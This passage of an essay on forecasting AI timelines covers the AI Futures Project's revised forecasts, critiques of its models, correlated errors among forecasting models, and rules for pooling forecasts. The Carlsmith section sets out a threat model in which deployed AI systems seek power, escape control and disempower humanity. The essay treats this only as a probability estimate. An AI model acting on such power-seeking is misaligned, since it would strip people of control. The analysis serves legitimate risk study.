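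Readers can also confuse two summaries of the same forecast. In August 2026, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent by October 2070. Because this forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year is well before its median. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland complained that several newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with its new median and reported that the forecast had moved much later. Some had also attributed a forecast with Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo, because the group's website displayed it by default. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

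### Different inputs to the same argument

People who accept the same list of steps can still reach very different answers. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, rather than the date of a milestone, by dividing the question into six premises. They concern AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help carry them out, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power.

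| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
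| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5 percent. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the argument and give their own figures. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The higher figure is nearly four million times the lower one. A reviewer would reach Soares's total by giving each premise about 96 percent, and Thorstad's by giving each about 8 percent.

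Smaller differences also compound quickly. Someone who gives each premise 90 percent gets 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, while someone who gives each 30 percent gets 0.3⁶, or 0.07 percent. They differ by a factor of three on each premise and by a factor of 729 on the conclusion. A person's errors also compound more when they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose each of the six probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If one underlying attitude, such as general optimism about technology, pushes them all the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of about 11.

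Yudkowsky has argued that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give too low an answer, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, and they forget other routes to the same outcome. They also fail to fully account for the earlier stages having already happened when they estimate the later ones. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, which left a 2 percent chance overall. But a candidate who has survived the first four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so the later stages should have higher probabilities.

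Carlsmith's fifth premise is open to the same mistake. Its probability is conditional on AI systems having already escaped control and done a trillion dollars of damage, so the usual safeguards have failed at least once. The argument also covers only one route to catastrophe. A person who skips the steps can make the opposite error and judge a vivid story more likely than its separate parts would allow. The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the list describes. Someone who listed six things that must go right for humanity to survive, and hesitated to give any of them a probability near 1, would overestimate the risk. Listing the steps to both catastrophe and survival is a useful check.

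In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the premises can produce a change that large. Raising the probability of each of the first five by 15 percent, for example from 40 percent to 46 percent, is enough to double the overall estimate.

### Different structures

When people disagree about a model's equations, changing its inputs won't bring them to agree. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model that accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario. Part of it concerned the version in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. In that version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes, at an 80 percent success rate. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings therefore add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, after which the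 horizon is infinite.

As titotal pointed out, that limit doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start or how capable it needs to become. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original value, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. Even a serious disagreement between Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic had little effect. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about 10 years, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months was enough. With 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes about 29 months and reaching Lifland's about 37. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the two thresholds would be more than two years apart.

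The 10 percent figure was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, yet the authors had given it no range of uncertainty. Titotal also thought the reasons for expecting this particular form of acceleration were weak. One reason was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this change, if it had any effect, would make past progress look faster than it was.

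Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, withdrew that argument, conceded other mistakes and offered titotal a $500 bounty. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but still thought a curve of that kind was plausible, because an AI that can manage a 100-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a 1,000-year one. He said that without the built-in acceleration, the model would still give superhuman coders more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He and titotal disagreed mainly about whether to model things nobody has measured. Titotal wanted more evidence for each part of the model, while Lifland thought a forecast limited to measured quantities would omit some of the most important causes.

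Both have a point. Leaving out an unmeasured cause sets its effect to zero, which is also a guess. But when a guessed curve gives almost the same date whatever the data, the data are little evidence for that date. A commenter on the exchange suspected that the authors had chosen parameters to fit their intuitions, and Lifland conceded that he had probably done so unintentionally to some extent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, he said that the timelines and takeoff forecasts had mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. The forecasts had some influence on the story, but moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

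Erdil argued for longer timelines by focusing on a different part of the structure. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use scarce chips. He argued that millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips would soon lack enough to run their experiments, so software alone was unlikely to cause an explosion. He expected growth to speed up only as AI spread through the wider economy, including the industries that make chips. He also thought AI still lacked abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects, that could take many years to develop.

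Economists often describe the relationship between two inputs with a formula like this one:

research effort = (½L^p + ½C^p)^(1/p)

L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and p measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose AI multiplies labour by 1,000 while computing power stays the same. If p is 1, so that labour can fully replace experiments, research effort rises about 500-fold. If p is close to 0, it rises about 32-fold. If p is −1, it doubles. The 500-fold rise suggests an explosion, and the doubling suggests Erdil's slower future.

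Past data do little to settle the matter. If labour and computing power both grow tenfold, effort grows tenfold whatever the value of p. Companies added both researchers and chips for most of the past decade, so very different formulas fit the record about equally well. The formulas give different predictions only when AI makes labour plentiful while chips stay scarce, which is the situation the models are meant to forecast.

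Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the opposite complaint about GATE. In a review that Epoch AI published, based on about three hours of reading, he wrote that as far as he could tell, its assumptions effectively ignored the possibility that AI becomes much faster or better than people at research. He also couldn't tell whether the model allowed superhuman AI to build chip factories more quickly. He did praise its account of how companies turn revenue from automation into chip factories.

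When Greenblatt ran GATE on its website, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He suspected that no choice of parameters would reproduce his view, but he wasn't certain, partly because the website was slow and one simulation never finished. If he was right, GATE's range of outcomes reflects uncertainty about the date given its equations, but not the chance that the equations are wrong.

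The technologist Ramez Naam also accepts that AI is helping to improve itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, better research taste alone sustained the acceleration in 38 percent of simulations with Lifland's settings. The two calculations define the feedback differently, but Naam's estimate is far below the threshold, while the model's results are quite close to it.

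### Judgement added outside the model

Forecasters often adjust a model's output. With Lifland's settings, for example, the AI Futures Model gave late 2030 for the automated coder, but his own median in December 2025 was mid 2032. He also forecast a faster takeoff than the model did, raising its 43 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years to 60 percent.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether to move the model's dates earlier or later. He felt strongly that the automated coder was no more than five years away, and he had private information that also pointed to earlier dates. But he thought it was better to be cautious, so he made the dates a year later. He also widened the range and left a 6 percent chance of no AGI by 2050.

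Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecasts with the group in August 2026, built his adjustments into the simulations. The model left out the automation of chip-making, which would shorten a long takeoff, so he capped the takeoff in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with all four options equally likely. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations to allow for delays not captured in the equations. These adjustments are guesses, but other people can see them and try different ones.

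Such adjustments are reasonable, since every model omits something and its builders usually know roughly what. It is much harder to tell whether they help. In April 2025, Lifland's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he moved the date to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. By December he said he was glad he had, because the improved model gave later dates. But in November 2026 he forecast that an AI able to replace human researchers, a harder milestone, would arrive in 2027. If that forecast is right, the original model's date was closer than his adjusted one.

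### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has recorded its revisions in unusual detail, so readers can see which of these sources of disagreement changed its forecast dates.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
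| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The group defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

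The move to later dates in 2025 came mostly from changes to the model. With median settings, one version of the April model gave a date for the superhuman coder of January 2027 or September 2028, depending on whether the horizon grew faster than exponentially. The December model gave December 2031, about five or three years later. Lifland attributed about two years of the five-year difference to a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. He attributed about a year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, to including the computing power that experiments need, and to revised parameters. Only about seven months of the five years came from AI systems improving more slowly on METR's tasks than the old settings had implied.

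Some of the remodelling corrected plain errors. The April model had assumed that software would not get harder to improve as it advanced, so an AI that doubled research effort would permanently double the rate of progress. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Correcting these errors changed the forecast date more than eight months of new data did.

In the spring, new evidence began to play a larger part in the forecast revisions. New AI systems kept improving quickly on METR's tasks, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the revision therefore still came from rethinking the target rather than from a measurement. At four months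 per doubling, the lower target alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

By August the group had three ways of estimating how capable an automated coder must be, which extended the trend in time horizons, in the leading AI company's revenue, or in coding uplift. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the uplift above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it also includes AI's effect on research.

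All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He said he had only guessed at the parameters and had not worked out the answers in his head. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simplified model before setting his own parameters.

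Three months later the forecasts changed again. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even the model's most aggressive forecast, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

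The surprise concerned the same part of the model that had moved the forecast dates later the year before. In 2025 the group fixed mistakes in that part and concluded that AI would give little help before it fully automated coding. METR's estimate suggests that AI was already helping a lot. So the corrected model was further from the truth on this point than the original, whose errors had happened to push its estimate in the right direction.

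To update the forecast, the group kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the simulations that fitted both figures tended to have slower growth. This is a sensible way to use new evidence, but it discards nearly all of the model's original range and relies on cases its builders had thought very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

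After 19 months, the forecasts are roughly back where they started. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and in November 2026 the group's members put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In between, his median had moved later by more than two years and Lifland's by about four. Forecasters who follow the evidence should revise in both directions, but swings of that size show that a single published median deserves little weight.

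### Whether the models are independent

Other forecasters had also underestimated the speed-up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic came closer, estimating 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's report. If the outside forecasters' errors had been independent, some of their estimates should have been too high.

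The models draw on some of the same earlier work. Davidson's model and GATE both set the computation requirement the way Cotra did, and the AI Futures Project kept effective compute as its main measure of progress. Davidson's model also shared Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that most criticisms of Davidson's model also apply to Cotra's. Davidson's date of 2043 was therefore not independent support for a mid-century forecast in 2023, because both estimates contained the same mistake.

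Forecasters also share data. Both METR's simple extrapolation and the first AI Futures Model depend on METR's measurements of task length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that these measurements overstate what AI can do at work, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites internal records from OpenAI and Google, where AI managed much shorter tasks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, every model fitted to METR's measurements has the same error, even if the models use different equations.

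The forecasters are a small group who influence one another. Lifland attributes part of his move to earlier dates in 2024 to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In early 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic persuaded Kokotajlo to move from 2027 to 2028, and that August he published an even later date after a conversation with Greenblatt. One of Greenblatt's private estimates also helped set the coding uplift in Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical assessment of that company's dates, lists Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland in its acknowledgements. Exchanging criticism this way probably improves each forecast, but it reduces the benefit of averaging them.

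Kokotajlo's three methods agreed in August 2026. He called them independent, and their data were largely separate, but each one set only the level of ability at which coding becomes fully automated. A single model, with the same equations for research and computing power, then turned that level into a date. The agreement was therefore evidence about the level, but it could not have revealed an error in the shared equations. Such an error could explain the surprise in November.

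In November the group listed several new extrapolations, including trends in research taste, in self-reported productivity and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI could do. These all dated the superhuman AI researcher to between mid 2027 and mid 2028. Most of this evidence came from one company. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying it was proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, gave some of the starkest warnings that followed. Treating each warning as new evidence would mean counting that report several times. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thezvi agreed that dates should move earlier but thought the group had gone too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher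 in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

A short calculation shows how much shared error matters. Suppose n models each have an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the n models then has an error with variance:

s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The formula is the variance of the sum divided by n². The variance of the sum contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of different models. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the variance of the average is s²/n, so the average of five models has a fifth of the variance of one model. If r is 0.8, the average of five models has a variance of (0.8 + 0.2/5)s², or 0.84s², and adding more models can never bring it below 0.8s².

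Suppose each model's date has a typical error of 10 years. Averaging five independent models reduces this to about 4.5 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still off by about 9.2 years, and the five models give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The spread among the models also understates their error, because it reflects only the errors they don't share. If s is the typical error and r the correlation, the models' variance around their own mean is s²(1 − r) on average, so the dates would typically scatter by about 4.5 years even though each one is off by about 10.

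Nobody knows the value of r for models of AI progress, because measuring it would require comparing many forecasts with many outcomes, and human-level AI will arrive at most once. Forecasts of inputs such as the growth of effective compute offer a partial check, and Cotra's and Davidson's errors on these were nearly identical.

### How climate scientists average related models

Climate scientists have argued about this problem for years. Assessments have often averaged climate models from research centres around the world, giving each model equal weight. The average usually matches the observed climate better than any single model does, because some of the errors cancel. But many of the models share code or descend from a common predecessor. In 2011, David Masson and Reto Knutti drew a family tree of the models based only on how similar their simulated climates were. Models from the same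 centre or with the same atmospheric component tended to sit close together.

In the same year, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that a set of 24 climate models was equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones. In the formula above, an average correlation of about 0.09 between the models' errors is enough to cause that reduction, so even weakly related errors greatly reduce the value of a large collection.

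Knutti and colleagues proposed in 2017 to replace equal votes with weights. In their scheme, the weight of model *i* is proportional to:

exp(−(Dᵢ/a)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/b)²))

Dᵢ is the distance between the model's results and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the model's distance from another model *j*. The sum covers all the other models. The constants *a* and *b* set how strictly to judge each distance. The numerator reduces the weight of a model that matches the observations badly, and the denominator reduces the weight of one that closely resembles others. If a centre submits the same model twice, the distance between the copies is 0, the denominator for each copy doubles, and the two together count as one.

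Two models can resemble each other because both are right, and the scheme's penalty for resemblance then takes weight away from the best models. Andreas Weigel and colleagues found in 2010 that badly chosen weights could do worse than equal ones, so equal weights may be safer when it is unclear how to choose. Others have tried to avoid relying on resemblance by tracing which models share code, since shared code is a reason to expect shared errors even before anyone compares the results.

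Tracing models' ancestry is easier to apply to AI forecasting than weighting models by their performance. The documentation for Cotra's, Davidson's and Epoch's models makes clear that they belong to one family, so a forecaster can avoid treating them as three independent pieces of evidence. But climate scientists can compare each model with more than a century of temperature records from thousands of places before deciding how far to trust it. For models of AI progress, there are only a few years of data on computing power and benchmark scores, and the builders have usually seen those data before choosing their equations.

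## The case for aggregating forecasts and models

Related models provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, but a forecaster still has to decide how much to believe each of them. The argument for aggregation is that nobody can yet tell which informed forecaster is right, so each one's view should get some weight.

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies this argument to the arrival of AI. He thinks most people should stop debating whether timelines are short or long and adopt a wide probability distribution. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to think it very unlikely that the informed people who disagree with them see the matter more clearly, but Ord points out that those people do see it more clearly about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

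Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He uses the term for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

Many forecasters already have broad distributions, though their reputations suggest otherwise. Kokotajlo, for example, is known for short timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to sometime after 2050. Someone who hears only "2030" will probably picture a range of two or three years.

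Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 of when AI will be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were about 2027, 2036 and 2063, respectively, but their distributions overlapped considerably. One can sample a date from an equal mixture by picking one of the three forecasters at random and then drawing a date from that person's distribution.

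A mixture of forecasts needs updating as the forecasters change their minds. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's dates were later than those he gave in 2023, and Erdil's were earlier. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. Some people accept Ord's argument without changing their forecasts much. A commenter on his essay, who gave an even chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, said deferring to other experts would widen that forecast a bit and make the median somewhat later.

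### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied the underlying question in simpler settings. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely. He says much the same about two meteorologists with equally good records who study the same data, when one predicts a 55 percent chance of rain and the other 45 percent.

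The *equal weight view* holds that a person should give the opinion of an epistemic peer, someone just as likely to be right about the question, as much weight as their own. The philosopher Adam Elga defended it against the objection that the peer has shown themselves to be unreliable by getting the wrong answer, which he argued leads to absurdity. Suppose two friends disagree about the winners of 100 horse races. If one of them could be 70 percent confident of being right each time, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times, and could conclude that they were the better judge without learning the result of any race.

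Lewis takes the view further in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any one peer. Suppose Adam gives a probability of 0.8 that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, his equal in every relevant respect, gives 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would say 0.6, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam started at 0.6 and then moved up a little because the shape of the leaves impressed him, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they are already part of the reason he said 0.8.

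Larger groups can do even better, as long as their members' errors are mostly unrelated. When some people know far more than others, Lewis recommends deferring to them almost completely, as someone with a sundial should defer to an atomic clock.

All of these arguments require a way to recognise peers without assuming an answer to the disputed question. Christensen's diners and meteorologists have track records, but nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. The basic case in *Epistemic modesty* (2017) is someone equally intelligent and well informed who has the same prior, but people who favour different reference classes for AI have different priors.

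Elga narrowed the equal weight view for disputes like this. He imagined Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is usually wrong about closely related matters, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion. Disagreements about AI also come in clusters. Two people who disagree about takeoff often disagree about how fast firms adapt and how far research depends on chips, so each can doubt the other's judgement on the whole subject. The equal weight view therefore requires less deference from committed forecasters than it first seems to, and more from newcomers, who have no settled opinions on the related questions and so no such reason to prefer one side.

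The view also implies that its believers should become less confident in it, because many philosophers reject it, as Weatherson (2013) observes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Lewis accepts the problem and proposes being modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant. This is a weakness in a general theory of belief, but it matters less for the practical claim that averaging is usually more accurate than picking a favourite, since tournaments can test that.

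### The linear and geometric pools

Agreeing to combine forecasts doesn't settle how to do it. Suppose three equally trusted forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 10 and 60 percent. The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities, and with equal weights it gives:

(1% + 10% + 60%) / 3 = 23.7%

The *geometric pool* averages the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking a root. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so these forecasts correspond to odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 3/2. With three equal weights, the root is a cube root:

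(1/99 × 1/9 × 3/2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.119

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, which here is 0.119 / 1.119, or 10.6 percent. The two rules therefore give about 24 percent and 11 percent from the same three opinions.

The difference comes from how much very low forecasts affect each rule. If the most optimistic forecaster says 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the linear pool falls only from 23.7 to 23.3 percent, but the geometric pool falls to about 2.5 percent. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric pool zero, whatever the other forecasts are. In the reviews of Carlsmith's argument, Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002 percent and Soares's estimate of 77 percent have a linear pool of about 39 percent and a geometric pool of about 0.08 percent.

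*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool with the example of two experts who say 1 percent and 10 percent, where the listener has no idea which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5 percent and the geometric pool about 3.2. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, then 5.5 percent follows from the rules of probability. But often both experts have made somewhat inaccurate judgements from much the same evidence. In that case there is no reason to treat their estimates as rival hypotheses, and the geometric pool becomes more attractive.

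### What each rule preserves

Theorists compare pooling rules by listing properties that a good rule should have and asking which rules have them.

| Property | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone agrees on everything, the pool agrees with them | Yes | Yes |
| The pooled probability of an event depends only on each person's probability for that event | Yes | No |
| New evidence that everyone reads the same way has the same effect before or after pooling | No | Yes |
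| Events that everyone considers unrelated stay unrelated in the pool | No | No |

Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules with both of the first two properties. Each person's weight must also be the same on every question, so an engineer can't have more weight on questions about chips while an economist has more on questions about spending. Otherwise, the pooled probabilities might not add up properly.

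The geometric pool lacks the second property, so its result can depend on how somebody divides the possibilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 10 percent to an AI catastrophe by 2050, 10 percent to advanced AI without a catastrophe, and 80 percent to no advanced AI. Another gives 10, 80 and 10 percent. Both forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and if that is the only question, both pools give 10 percent. But a geometric pool of all three outcomes multiplies the two forecasters' probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root, which gives 0.10, 0.28 and 0.28. Rescaling these to add up to 1 makes the chance of catastrophe 15 percent, higher than either forecaster believes.

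The linear pool fails the third property in the table, *external Bayesianity*, because its result depends on whether the group pools before or after updating on new evidence. Dietrich notes that geometric rules are known for satisfying this property. For example, the forecasters who gave 1, 10 and 60 percent might see new evidence that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each would multiply their odds by four, which gives 3.9, 30.8 and 85.7 percent, and the linear pool of these is 40 percent. If the group had pooled first and then multiplied the odds by four, it would have reached 55 percent. The geometric pool is 32 percent in either order.

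Updating the weights in a linear pool can avoid this problem. The forecaster who said 60 percent gave the evidence a higher probability of appearing than the others did, and so deserves more weight once it appears. With updated weights, the linear pool also gives 55 percent in either order. Dietrich and List say that fixed linear weights suit a group that wants to represent its members fairly, but are hard to justify when the goal is accuracy. For accuracy, they recommend the geometric pool when people share the same information, and a rule that multiplies probabilities when each person has private information.

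### Extremising

An example that Lewis attributes to the programmer Hal Finney shows why private information matters. Two coins both land heads. One person sees only the first coin and another sees only the second, and each reports a 50 percent chance that both are heads. Any average of their reports is 50 percent. But once they hear each other's reports, each should be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero.

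Averaging forecasts can understate the combined evidence when forecasters have different information, and *extremising* partly corrects for this. After pooling, the forecaster raises the odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50 percent. Suppose two people start at 50 percent and separate clues move each of them to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Averaging gives only 80 percent, but extremising with *a* = 2 gives 94 percent. If their clues overlap, the right power is smaller.

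The evidence for aggregating forecasts comes mainly from tournaments. Ville Satopää and colleagues examined forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions and found that a geometric pool with extremising did better than several common methods. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, they estimated that the extremising power with the best Brier score was between 1.161 and 3.921. A later comparison using questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also favoured the geometric pool over the ordinary average and the median, but extremising made it slightly worse.

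Extremising can greatly change the pooled estimate of a small risk. The geometric pool of 1, 10 and 60 percent was 10.6 percent. It falls to about 4 percent with *a* = 1.5, and to about 8 percent and about 0.02 percent at the two ends of Satopää's range.

The correction may even go in the wrong direction. Extremising usually pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, which makes sense if forecasters started near 50 percent. But if two forecasters both start at 1 percent, and separate pieces of evidence raise each of them to 10 percent, then each piece has multiplied the odds by 11. Together they multiply the odds by 121, from 1/99 to about 1.2, so the combined forecast should be 55 percent. Ordinary extremising with *a* = 2 would give 1.2 percent. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who gave the practice a theoretical basis in 2021, pushed the average away from a known starting probability instead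 of from 50 percent. For an AI catastrophe, forecasters disagree about the starting probability too, so it is safer not to extremise at all.

We can't learn much from tournaments about which rule is best for such risks. If an event has a true chance of 1 percent, a forecast of 0.1 percent scores worse than a forecast of 1 percent by an average of only 0.00016 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. A method could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about rare disasters and still win a tournament about elections and missile tests.

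### Pooling dates and weighting models

For dates, forecasters can pool whole distributions. A mixture, which is a linear pool of distributions, is usually wider than its typical member:

variance of the mixture = average variance of the members + variance of their means

Suppose three forecasters expect AI around 2030, 2040 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance of an equally weighted mixture of their forecasts is the average variance, 25, plus the variance of the means, (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67. The total is about 92, so the mixture has a standard deviation of about 9.6 years, nearly twice that of any single forecast. Averaging the three dates and keeping the 5-year spread would treat the disagreement as if it contained no information. A geometric pool gives this same result if the distributions are normal.

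Forecasters can revise the weights in a mixture as evidence comes in, just as they can with reference classes. If two models start with equal weight, and one gave 80 percent to an event that then occurs while the other gave 20 percent, their new weights are:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%, and 20%

After a second success of the same kind, the weights are 94 and 6 percent, and after a third, about 98 and 2. Because the weights shift so quickly, it matters whether the successes are separate events. Three benchmark results that all reflect the same new training method are closer to one success than three. The calculation also compares the models only with one another. If all of them are wrong, it will still eventually put nearly all the weight on one, so it is sensible to reserve some weight in case none is right, as Cotra did with her anchors.

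Epoch AI tried a simpler kind of weighting in a 2023 review of AI timelines. Eight staff members weighted five explicit models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate. They separately weighted five judgement-based forecasts, including those from Metaculus and from Samotsvety, a team of successful tournament forecasters.

The review used a different rule for each group. The models started from different assumptions, so it treated them as rival hypotheses and combined them with a linear pool. The judgements were people's all-things-considered views, so it combined their information with a geometric pool. These were the main results:

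| | Most heavily weighted | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Cotra's biological anchors (50%), Davidson's semi-informative priors (28%) | 27% | 2089 |
| Judgements | Samotsvety (40%), Metaculus (23%) | 57% | 2045 |

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the exercise shows how much the results depend on the choice of inputs. One staff member gave biological anchors 83 percent of the weight and another gave it 14 percent. Together, the models imply a 41 percent chance by 2050 with the first person's weights and about 16 percent with the second's. Epoch AI warned that its results were even more sensitive to the method of aggregation, but for 2050 the method makes little difference. A geometric pool of the models would have given about 24 percent, and a linear pool of the judgements would have given the same 57 percent. The big gap was between explicit models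 and human judgement, and the review left readers to decide how to weigh the two.

In the comments on Epoch's summary of the review, one reader wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. Another noticed that one model forecast when engineers could copy a human brain in software, which is a separate route to transformative AI and not really a rival to the other models. Averaging models of different routes is a mistake, because transformative AI arrives if either route succeeds. Biological anchors gave 47 percent by 2050 and brain copying gave 25 percent. Their average is 36 percent, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2050 is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60 percent.

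### Cluster thinking

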